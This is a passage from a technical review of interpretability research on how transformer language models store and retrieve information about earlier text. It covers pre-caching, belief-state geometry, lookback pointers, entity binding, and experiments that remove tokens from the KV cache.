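Ordinary two-layer models learned to do this even with p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten outputs will need a given sine (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The ordinary model's loss, divided by p, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Training can therefore lead a model to store information at a position even if later outputs usually don't need it.

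After the first layer, the residual vector at each position contained that position's own sine but none from earlier positions. After the second, it contained the sum of the previous ten sines along a single direction. The sum of ten independent terms accounts for only a tenth of the variance in any one of them, so little about the individual sines could be recovered from the sum at the last position. In this task, pre-caching meant storing each sine at its own position for later positions to retrieve, so evidence of pre-caching doesn't by itself support the whole-prefix account.

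For ordinary text, the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 Small on sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of context. Another model was trained to make the best possible predictions from the ordinary model's earlier vectors, without also having to produce vectors useful at later positions. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens seems to reduce the ordinary model's accuracy at the current token very little.

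Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models. In the Pythia family, however, the gap grew with size up to the largest model they tested, at 2.8 billion parameters. Current frontier models are far larger, and in a sequence of 64 tokens a model gains little by preparing for anything distant.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in four-layer models they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 3.29 with pre-caching blocked and 2.53 without blocking. This is surprising if pre-caching matters more in larger models, since these models are far smaller than GPT-2.

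A difference in method may explain some of it. In Wu and colleagues' version, the weights that compute keys and values still learn from attention to earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the keys and values of earlier tokens, which would prevent those weights from learning how to read earlier positions. If so, the 0.76 gap reflects poorer reading as well as the lack of preparation. The two groups also used different texts, and the TinyStories models were trained for only 1,000 steps.

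The features in the TinyStories models are easier to interpret than the loss. Probes on the residual stream could read parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well in myopic models as in ordinary ones, and direct learning influenced these features more than pre-caching did in every layer. The exception was a token's position in the original story, from which the researchers had cut a 64-token extract. Pre-caching influenced this feature more in the middle layers. This fits the idea that features for broad properties of a text depend more on later use than grammatical features do, although it is only one feature.

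### Immediate and later effects in Gemma 2 2B

Repeating a large model's training run would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues looked for a measure that needs only the finished model. They took features from an SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they found tokens where it was most active, removed it at one such token at a time, and measured how much each later prediction changed.

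Let d(j) be the change in the prediction of token j, measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the feature is removed at position i, then

Q(w) = [d(i + 2) + d(i + 3) + …] / d(i + 1)

A feature has a Q of 0.5 if it affects all later predictions combined half as much as it affects the next one. Rofin and colleagues show that, close to the final weights, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. They assume that the model fits its data perfectly and that the change is small, and their argument doesn't cover earlier stages of training.

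The values ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features with extreme values were disproportionately about code, mathematics or the formal structure of text, and this was true at both ends. Among the lowest were features for HTML references to scripts and for the article "An". The highest was for terms associated with class and method definitions in programs. This makes some sense, because "An" strongly restricts the next word, while the start of a class definition affects the structure of everything inside it. (The largest values probably owe a lot to a denominator close to zero, so I would trust the ranking more than the numbers.)

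Rofin and colleagues had automatic descriptions of the features and used another language model to label them, so some labels are likely to be wrong. Steering gave some independent support. When they added high-Q features to the residual stream during generation, the model wrote more code and punctuation, but they saw no such effect with low-Q features.

Rofin and colleagues removed each feature at only one token, so a high Q means that later predictions depended on information at that position. The experiments on language neurons changed a neuron at every token, so they could not show this. But removing one copy of a widely copied feature may have no effect. The researchers left out 1,819 of the 16,384 features because removing them changed too little, and some of those may be the text-wide features most relevant to this question. The measurement also covers only the residual stream and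 the ten tokens after the removal.

Rofin and colleagues used Q to test whether pre-caching explains why a model's vectors help to predict tokens beyond the next one. If it does, features with a high Q should contribute most to these predictions. They trained linear maps from the residual vector to tokens up to five places further ahead, then checked which features the maps relied on. In every case, features with a higher Q contributed less.

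They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and it does favour that explanation for look-ahead over a few tokens. A feature that helps predict the next word also tends to carry information about the words after it. But the result doesn't show that pre-caching is rare. A linear map can pick up a particular word at a fixed distance, but a feature such as "we are inside a class definition" may be useful to later positions without predicting any such word. The distinction between breadcrumbs and pre-caching also matters for attempts to decode whole upcoming paragraphs from one position, which could succeed without any preparation by the model.

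### What a good predictor has to keep

So far, the reason a position would hold more information than it needs has been how training works. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, start instead from the information that ideal prediction requires.

They assume that a hidden Markov model generates the text. This is a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each state. That list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. If η is the current belief and T(x) contains the probabilities of emitting token x and moving from each state to each other state, the new belief after seeing x is

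η′ = η T(x) / (the sum of the entries of η T(x))

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. There are three hidden states, according to whether the process is about to emit the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the pattern should hold these beliefs:

| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
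|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

For the second row, the 1 was either the fixed 1, which has probability 1/3, or a random bit that came out as 1, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first possibility is twice as likely, so the observer should give it a probability of 2/3.

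The histories 01 and 1101 lead to the same belief, so the difference between them never helps predict future tokens, and an ideal predictor can forget it. The histories 10 and 01 give the same prediction for the next token but not for the next two, which can be 00 after 01 but not after 10. A good predictor of the whole sequence must therefore remember more than it needs to predict the next token, but less than the full history.

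Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on two such processes, with sequences of 10 tokens, and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct belief state. For the first process, called Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal, and the map recovered it from the last layer's vector. The map still worked on the other 80% of the data when they fitted it on 20%. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

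The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. There are 36 possible beliefs about it, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The linear map could recover these beliefs from the vectors of all layers at a position combined, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31), so the vectors at that position held distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token.

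A summary of the preceding text may be spread over the layers at one position, and a probe on one layer's MLP activations would then miss it. The two results are also consistent with the last layer's vector being used only to predict the next token. Mess3 beliefs affect that prediction and remain in the last layer. Many distinctions in the second process don't affect it, so they can disappear before the last layer.

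A recurrent network carries a single state from token to token and can't recover anything it discards, so an optimal predictor of this kind provably must keep everything relevant to the future in that state. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". A transformer can go back to earlier positions through attention, so if one position leaves out a distinction, a later position can still work it out from the original tokens. The experiments show that small transformers represent beliefs at each position, but not that transformers have to. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly without a linear representation of beliefs.

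### From a board to a text

Shai and colleagues note that in games such as Othello, each board determines the distribution of future moves, so the boards serve as belief states. This is a reason to expect OthelloGPT to represent the board at every move. But a belief state has one probability for every hidden state, and there are up to 7 × 10²⁹ ways to arrange discs on an Othello board. No residual vector has that many entries, so a transformer would have to compress the belief.

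OthelloGPT represents each square separately. The board has 64 squares with three possible states each, so 192 directions are enough to describe it, fewer than the 512 entries in the residual vector. This works because the observer always knows the exact board and the board divides neatly into squares.

Language has neither advantage, because a reader is usually uncertain about what a text describes, and nobody knows of a fixed list of features that would be sufficient for all its possible continuations. The number of relevant facts in a story also grows with its length, whereas an Othello board stays the same size.

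Othello also differs from text in how much context each prediction needs. Almost every Othello prediction depends on discs from all over the board, so a model needs most of the board at every move, whereas most words depend heavily on only a small part of the preceding text. OthelloGPT therefore shows that one position can hold a complete, usable summary when each prediction needs one, but it gives much less reason to expect such a summary at an ordinary word in a novel.

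The belief-state argument seems to imply too strong a conclusion when applied to text. A later sentence may quote any earlier sentence word for word, so a summary sufficient to predict every possible continuation would have to include nearly all the exact wording. An ideal recurrent network would therefore need nearly the whole prefix in its state. A transformer doesn't need to store all of this at one token, because it can copy the quotation from the positions where the words first appeared.

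## Story facts left at earlier tokens and fetched on demand

When a question follows a short story, the model gets no information about which fact it will need until the question arrives. It could gather every fact at the last token in advance, or leave each fact at the words that stated it and fetch the right one later. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how the 80-layer model Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers such questions. It found that the answer reaches the last token in late layers, and that the vector there contains a pointer to the answer for many layers before that.

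### Swapping the last token's vector

Each story has two characters, two containers and two drinks. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should predict "coffee" at the colon. The characters can't see each other's actions, so the right answer is "unknown" if the question is what Carla believes the bottle contains. The model therefore has to match the character as well as the container. It answered 95% of these questions correctly.

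Prakash and colleagues used activation patching on 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model answered correctly. In the second story of the pair, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink. The question stays the same. They saved the residual vector at the colon in the second story and put it in place of the vector at the colon in the first. There are three likely results:

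- If the answer remains "coffee", the swap has changed nothing that matters for it.
- If the answer becomes "tea", the vector already contained the answer to the second story.
- If the answer becomes "beer", the vector contained the answer's place in the order. Tea is the first drink in the second story, and beer is the first drink in the first.

When the researchers swapped the vector at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". That is the wrong answer to both stories, so it would be hard to explain unless the model fetched the drink after the swap. When they swapped the vector after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to fetch the drink between layers 52 and 56.

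The swap also removes any information about the first story from the colon's vector. The new vector comes from a story that doesn't mention beer, so "beer" can only have come from an earlier position, through attention in a later layer. This is good evidence that the model can answer without a copy of the drink at the last position.

### How a lookback works

Prakash and colleagues call this way of fetching a fact a lookback. The model answers the question about Carla's cup with two of them:

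1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering label, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. The label occupies a few directions in the residual stream and doesn't depend on the word itself.
2. Attention copies the labels of Carla and the cup to "coffee". The vector there now contains "second character" and "second container" as well as coffee's own label, "second drink".
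3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention copies their labels to those words in the question, and from there to the colon.
4. At the colon, attention heads compute queries from these labels. The labels at "coffee" give it a matching key, so the heads attend to "coffee" and bring back "second drink".
5. Later heads use "second drink" in the same way. They attend to "coffee" again and this time bring back the word.

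The address is the label that stays beside the fact, and the pointer is the label that moves to the colon. They can differ as long as they produce a matching query and key.

Swaps at other words support the earlier steps. The layer ranges in Llama-3-70B-Instruct were:

| Position of the swapped vectors | Layers | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | 20–34 | Changes to the other drink in the story |
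| Both drinks | 33–38 | Changes to the other drink in the story |
| Colon | 34–52 | Changes to the drink at the place given by the pointer |
| Colon | after 56 | Changes to the drink from the other story |

For the swap at the drinks, the second story had the same two sentences in the opposite order. The researchers replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors at the same words in the other story. Bob fills the bottle with beer in both stories, so if the model matched drinks to characters by name, the answer should have stayed the same. It changed from "coffee" to "beer", as expected if the model matches them by order.

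The swap at the characters and containers worked only when the researchers held the drinks' vectors fixed. Otherwise the new labels reached both the drinks and the colon, so the address and the pointer still matched.

Some stories also say whether one character can observe the other. To change this information, Prakash and colleagues swapped vectors at the sentence that states it, at the question and answer tokens, or at both. Swapping at the sentence alone in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did swapping at the later tokens alone after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when they swapped the vectors at both places. This looks like joint storage, because in those layers the information affects the answer only when the vectors at both places agree. It is still uncertain exactly what the model fetches in this case.

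Experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results. On BigToM, another set of stories, the pointer appeared at layers 33 to 51 of the original model and the answer after layer 59. However, the pointer occupied quite different directions in the residual stream from those in the first set, so a probe trained on one set of stories might miss it in the other.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn lookbacks because they can't predict every question about a text, and it is easier to store addresses beside facts that may be useful later. These prompts begin with instructions that the question will be about what a character believes is in a container. Listing both facts at the end of the story would have taken little space, since there were only two drinks, but the model still fetched the answer from the drink's token.

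### Binding a person to a place

Researchers call the link between an entity and its attribute binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), the model read that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and then had to say which city one of them lives in. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a shared label, or binding ID, to each pair:

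vector at the person = f(person) + b(k)

vector at the country = g(country) + c(k)

where k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The vectors b(k) and c(k) may differ, but the model treats them as belonging together.

To test this in LLaMA-30B, they estimated the average difference between the two labels from 500 samples, then added it to one country's vectors and subtracted it from the other's to swap the countries' labels. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's labels had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

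Another of their experiments gives better evidence about whether the model relies on copies of the fact at later words. They replaced the vectors at "France", in every layer, with vectors from a text that names a different country, and left the vectors at all other words of the story unchanged. Any copies at the words after "France" were therefore still there, and if the model relied on them, they should have favoured the old answer. The model instead gave the new country's capital as Alice's city.

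The facts are not always confined to a single token. For people, Feng and Steinhardt had to replace the vectors at the next token too, because it also carried the binding. They also found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where the model first read a list such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". Replacing the vectors at the end of each option was almost enough to exchange the letters, even though the tokens there were the same in both versions. The model had apparently copied the letter forward to the end of its option, so the vectors there summarized a few tokens by holding a copy of the fact itself, not just a label.

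*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the vector at a name can't contain a value that appears only later in the text, but it can contain an address that a later vector will associate with that value. The name may therefore help the model retrieve the fact even if no probe can find the fact there.

### Pointers that contain more than order

Ordering labels explain retrieval well in stories with two or three facts, but much less well in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" with up to 20 pairs or groups. They swapped the residual vector at the last token just before the model retrieved the answer, and designed the texts so that three kinds of pointer would lead to different answers:

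- A positional pointer gives the place of the pair in the list.
- A lexical pointer identifies the word in the question, such as "Ann", and leads to whatever goes with it.
- A reflexive pointer identifies the answer itself, such as "ale", and leads to that word wherever it is in the list.

The models used a mixture of all three. With 20 groups, position explained most answers at the beginning and end of the list but only about 20% in the middle, where the model often chose a neighbouring group instead. To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each item i in the list a score

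Y(i) = positional term + lexical term + reflexive term

The positional term is a bell curve centred on the position the pointer gives, and it is wider in the middle of the list. Each of the other terms adds to the score of only one item. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, the predicted probabilities averaged 0.95 similarity to the model's own, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability.

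Other researchers have looked for these pointers in the comparison between queries and keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) used 3,000 prompts with nine pairs each to separate the order signal from the lexical signal in that comparison.

The reflexive pointer makes it harder to say that the last token holds only a reference. To test whether this pointer was already the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the vector from a text in which Ann loves cod and put it into one that never mentions cod. The model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they made the swap one layer later. The model could therefore use the earlier vector to find "cod" in the text, but not yet to output it.

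But a pointer that can pick out "cod" among many foods must contain information that distinguishes cod from the others, so a probe might be able to decode the answer from it before the model retrieves the word. Of the three kinds, only a purely positional pointer contains no information about the answer without the rest of the text.

### Copies that the model might not use

Patching can't rule out the whole-prefix account, because the last position might have held all the facts without the model using them. When the colon's vector from the second story led to "beer", it might also have contained "tea" in a form that later layers didn't use. Different prefixes almost always give different vectors, so the drink is probably still identifiable from the colon's vector in principle. Removing the earlier words from the cache would test what the model can do without them, but researchers need to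 decode the vectors to find unused copies of the facts.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, did this for texts about seven boxes. Each text first lists what is in the boxes and then describes changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2. It ends with "Box 1 contains the". At that last "the", they trained three kinds of linear probe on the residual stream of CodeLlama-13B:

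| What the probe predicts | Accuracy on objects in the text | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box, if any, an object is in | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Whether an object is in the box in question | near 0.9 | about 0.5 |

The third kind also did well at predicting whether the text had mentioned an object at all. The last token therefore had a readable list of the objects and the contents of one box, but little about how the other objects were arranged. The list is a text-wide feature, so this result fits the selective-summary account better than strict local storage.

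Tang and colleagues also tried the full stop at the end of the last change, just before the question, and the other words of the question. The model might have had the full arrangement before the question and no longer kept it once it became irrelevant. None of these tokens gave better results than "the", which is the most direct evidence here against a complete summary stored at the end of the story.

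The model's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't keep an accurate record of every box. When an object leaves a box, the model adds a tag that such a record would make unnecessary. The tag makes the model less likely to name that object, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues predicted errors from this tag and then observed them.

In OthelloGPT, by contrast, probes could read nearly the whole board at each move. But linear probes failed at first because researchers had trained them to predict the wrong feature, and the same could be true here. A linear probe trained to predict ordering labels, or a nonlinear probe, might recover the arrangement of the boxes. The low accuracy therefore makes unused copies less likely but doesn't rule them out.

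Facts can also reach a later position before they are needed. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used texts in which a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, followed by "Consider the cup". Probes on the residual stream at the final "cup" could decode both colours better than chance, although nothing in the text had yet called for either. How well they could do so depended on how far back the colours were, and Steele and colleagues concluded that the model rereads the colours from their source instead of carrying them along. Mentioning the cup again seems to be enough to prompt retrieval. A fair test for stored copies should therefore use a position that doesn't mention the entity, such as the full stop that Tang and colleagues tried.

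Once the question is known, several positions may fetch the same answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, where the answer was a letter in one part of the image. The pointer to that part reached the colon before the letter did, and certain attention heads at the colon then fetched the letter from the image. When the researchers changed the pointer but kept those heads' original queries, the model gave its original answer 98.4% of the time. But some tokens before the colon also read the letter from the image. So finding an answer at more than one position doesn't show that the model stored it there before it was needed.

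### What this means for the MLP activations

None of these experiments swapped or probed MLP activations. Prakash and colleagues swapped residual vectors, then compared the important directions with the query and value weights of attention heads. Feng and Steinhardt, Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues also worked with residual vectors or attention heads.

We can still learn something about the MLPs from the swap at the colon. The colon is the last position before the answer, so the MLP activations there can affect the answer's first token only through the residual stream at that position. A swap after layer 50, for example, replaces everything the MLPs in the first 50 layers added there. If those MLPs had supplied the drink in a form the model uses, the answer would have been "tea". It was "beer", so their activations didn't determine which drink the model named, except by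 contributing to the pointer.

This inference is only about what the model uses to answer, so the activations might still encode the drink in a form that doesn't affect the answer. Only a probe on the activations themselves could detect that. After layer 56, the residual stream encodes the drink, so the MLP activations in later layers could encode it too.

The MLPs may also help to build or read the pointer. If the question is what Carla believes is in the bottle, "coffee" matches the character and "beer" matches the container. A head that added up the two matches might give both drinks the same score, and the model would need another step to reach "unknown". MLPs combine two pieces of information in this way when a model recognises a full name, so they could plausibly do it here, but the experiments so far don't show whether they do.

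## Removing earlier tokens from the cache

When a model answers a question by retrieving a word from earlier in the text, later positions may also hold redundant copies of that word. Researchers can test for this by deleting the original from the KV cache and checking whether the model can still answer. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Timothy DeLise and Seth Cromelin tried this with five open models: Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026.

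Their prompts state a secret code, continue with filler about things like trees, roads and tools, and end with "Question: What is the secret code? Answer:". Each model processed the prompts in three ways:

- With a rolling cache, the model reads the whole prompt in order but keeps the keys and values of only the latest 512 positions. Each new position pushes out the oldest, and the model doesn't recompute the others.
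- With the last window, the model receives only the final 512 tokens and computes all their vectors from scratch.
- With the full prompt, the model can use everything.

At the end of the prompt, the rolling cache and the last window cover the same 512 tokens, but the model computed the vectors in the rolling cache while older tokens were still in it. If the code came before those 512 tokens, a model given only the last window can do no better than chance. If the model does better than that with a rolling cache, the keys and values of later tokens must contain information about the code.

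DeLise and Cromelin scored each trial by comparing the model's output for four possible codes, each a single token. A trial counted as correct if the right code had the highest output, so guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. The prompt doesn't list the four codes.

### How far information can travel

Suppose that each position can attend to W positions, including itself. Let R(l) be the furthest distance back from which a token can affect a vector after l layers. Before the first layer, the vector depends only on the current token, so R(0) = 0. In each layer, a position can read a vector up to W − 1 positions back, and that vector may already depend on tokens R(l) further back. So

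R(l + 1) = R(l) + (W − 1)

and after all L layers the maximum reach is L(W − 1). *LT2* (2026) proves the same formula by induction. With 32 layers and a window of 512, it gives 16,352 tokens. (In the rolling-cache experiments, a new token attends to 512 cached positions as well as itself, so the exact figure is 32 × 512 = 16,384. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, count in this second way, which gives about 131,000 tokens for that model's own window of 4,096.)

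The formula gives the tokens that could affect a vector, not the ones that have a noticeable effect. Only one path covers the maximum distance, and it goes through the oldest visible position in every layer. If attention were spread evenly over 512 positions, each step would pass on 1/512 of what was there, and 32 steps would leave about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁷ of it. Trained attention heads are much more selective, but MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective range is only about one window, however many layers a model has. It attributes this to dilution and residual connections, which make the influence of distant tokens decay exponentially.

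The reach also depends on which layer uses the information. *CItruS* (2024) points out that after l layers a vector can contain information from at most l windows back. If the heads that retrieve a particular fact are in layer 3, they can't retrieve it from more than three windows back, even in a model with 32 layers.

### When the code is out of reach

DeLise and Cromelin describe the code's position by its offset, the number of tokens from the code to the first of the final 512 tokens. At offset 0, the code is the first of those 512 tokens, and at +1 it comes just before them.

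With the rolling cache, all five models scored 100% at +1 in the first experiment, while the average with the last window was 24.4%. The model processes each token before it drops the oldest cached position, so the last token of the prompt can still attend directly to a code at +1. The +1 score is therefore not strong evidence that later tokens carry the code. At +2, the model has already dropped the code's keys and values when it processes the last token, so the answer has to come from positions after the code. DeLise and Cromelin call this use of later positions latent information relay.

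At an offset of +k, only the last k − 1 tokens are cut off from the code. At +2, for example, the second-to-last token can still read the code directly and pass it on to the last. The question and "Answer:" take up about ten tokens, so at +2 to +5 most of the question's tokens can still read the code directly. A success at these offsets could therefore be ordinary retrieval with one extra step, after the model has identified what to retrieve. At +10, almost all of the question's tokens are cut off, and at +32 all of them are, so success at these larger offsets is better evidence that filler tokens held the code before the question.

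### Three experiments

The first experiment covered offsets from −5 to +5, and the second from −10 to +10, with 100 trials per offset for each model and condition. In the second, a longer phrase introduced the code: "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:". Accuracy with the rolling cache was:

| Model | First experiment, +2 | Second experiment, +2 | Second experiment, +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
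| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

With 100 trials, guessing has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the smallest model's scores are not clearly better than chance. Mistral and Glimmer do very well even at +10, where few if any of the question's tokens could attend directly to the code.

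The longer phrase in the second experiment also separates the code from its definition. At offset 0, the code is visible in both conditions but the phrase before it is not. Average accuracy was 95.8% with the rolling cache and 40.2% with the last window. The cached vectors must therefore have contained the information that this token was the secret code. That information could be in the vectors for the code itself or for the filler tokens after it, since the phrase was visible when the model processed either.

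The third experiment puts more distance between the definition and the code. The prompt opens with 128 tokens of filler, followed by a statement that this is a memory test and that the secret is the value immediately after a certain marker. The marker and the code come after a gap of 32 to 1,024 filler tokens, and more filler follows them. DeLise and Cromelin combined seven gaps with six offsets from −32 to +256. They ran 100 trials per combination for each model with the rolling cache, and 20 for each of the two controls.

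The hardest combinations have a gap of at least 512 tokens and an offset of at least +32. In these, the definition leaves the cache before the model reaches the code, and the code leaves it before the question begins. Glimmer averaged 62.9% over these twelve combinations and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to chance. Assuming a model guesses with 25% accuracy whenever it cannot recover the code, Glimmer recovered it in about half of the trials, since (0.629 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.51, and Mistral in about a fifth. When the gap was shorter than 512 tokens but the code had left the cache before the question began, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%.

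A model may not need the definition in this experiment, because a code after an odd marker stands out from notes about trees and roads. In the second experiment, models with the last window did better than chance at offset 0 even though they had no access to the definition. Still, Glimmer's accuracy fell by more than 30 points when the gap grew beyond the cache, so the definition probably helped. Where it did help across a gap of 1,024 tokens, at least two intermediate positions must have passed it on. The code needed only one intermediate position, even at +256, because some filler tokens still in the cache had been close enough to attend to the code directly.

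### What the cached vectors hold

These results count against a strict local-storage account, at least for Mistral and Glimmer. The code doesn't help predict words about roads and weather, but the positions of those words still held enough information for the model to name the code later. This is stronger evidence than the language neurons provide, because knowing a text's language helps with nearly every prediction.

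However, the results don't favour the whole-prefix account over the selective-summary account. The prompt labels one token as a secret code, and in the third experiment it also includes a warning about a memory test, so any sensible summary would contain the code. A model might retain the code and lose everything else. Asking about an ordinary detail of the filler, such as which tool came first, would test the whole-prefix account better.

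The design also can't show where in the cache the code is. In Mistral 7B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per position across the keys and values of all 32 layers, or about 33.6 million for 512 positions. The code might be at a single position, copied to hundreds of them, or stored jointly across positions. The test shows only that the positions together contain the code in a form the model can use.

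A failure is also hard to interpret. DeLise and Cromelin acknowledge that the cached vectors might contain information about the code that the model can't use to answer this question.

### Lost first tokens

Some of the failures may have nothing to do with the code. Many models give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, regardless of what they are. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of removing these first tokens in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. With a rolling cache of 1,024 positions, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (lower is better) of 5,158 without the first tokens, and 5.40 when the cache kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly matters.

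The damage varies a lot between models. Pythia-12B's perplexity rose only from 12.09 to 21.62, with a cache of 2,048. The Qwen models and Llama 3.1 may therefore have done worse than Mistral and Glimmer partly because they depend more on the first tokens. Four of the five models still did well in the third experiment after the first tokens were gone, when the code was visible and the gap was short, so they hadn't collapsed completely. But a milder disturbance could still stop a model from reading a faint trace of the code. A fairer test would keep the first four tokens in the cache. This wouldn't reveal the code, because tokens that come before it can't contain it.

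Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens in the cache and found no sign that later tokens relayed information from the removed ones. They gave a version of Llama-2-7B a long stream of lines and asked about earlier ones. With a cache of 2,048 positions, its accuracy was 75.3% when the answer was 1,840 tokens back and zero when it was 2,300 tokens back. Larger caches moved this cutoff further back but did not remove it.

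Differences between the two tasks could explain this. With four options, a faint trace of the earlier text can raise accuracy above 25%, but it may never produce the right answer when the model has to answer without options. Every line in the stream also contains something the model might have to recall, whereas the secret-code prompts single out one token. We would expect this pattern from a model that keeps a limited summary, although the two studies also used different models.

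### Does sliding-window training explain the difference?

Mistral and Glimmer, unlike the other three models, were trained with sliding-window attention, which lets each position attend only to a fixed number of recent positions. This training favours passing information forward, because later positions can't always attend to the tokens it came from. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) cites evidence that sliding windows improve long-term memorisation by encouraging models to learn dependencies beyond the window. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Mistral did better than the slightly larger Llama.

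But there are only five models, and they differ in many other ways. Glimmer is by far the largest, and Meta distilled it from a bigger model. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Glimmer repeats a pattern of three layers with windows of 2,048 tokens and one layer with full attention and no position encoding. In normal use, every fourth layer can read any earlier token directly. Glimmer therefore has less need for relay than Mistral, whose layers all have a limited window, but Glimmer still did better than Mistral. Model families also differ in how they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than MLPs do at the last token of a subject's name.

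DeLise and Cromelin suggest training matched models on the same data, with and without a rolling cache and tasks that require information to cross the edge of the window. Until someone does this, I would treat sliding-window training as only a plausible explanation.

### Cutting individual connections

A rolling cache removes a position for every later token and in every layer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) introduced a more selective method called attention knockout. To stop position r from reading position c in a given layer, the method sets the attention score for that pair to minus infinity before the model turns scores into weights. Position r then gives c a weight of exactly zero in that layer, while other positions can still read c.

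"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocked attention to earlier tokens in prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". It used about 1,200 prompts each for a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, all of which the model had answered correctly. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a block of middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words instead lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject.

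Each block covered 9 layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. Geva and colleagues chose blocks because information cut off in one layer may already have reached the last position in an earlier one. A large drop shows that the connection matters. But information may still reach the last position before the first layer of the block, so the connection may carry information even when the drop is small.

They also examined the residual vector at the subject's last token. In the later layers, close to half of the 50 vocabulary tokens it pointed to most strongly were words that Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject. Setting the early MLPs' outputs at that position to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. MLP activations at the end of a name can thus supply many facts that the current prompt doesn't ask for. But these facts come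 from the model's weights, so this isn't evidence that the activations hold the preceding text.

### A cache test for one position

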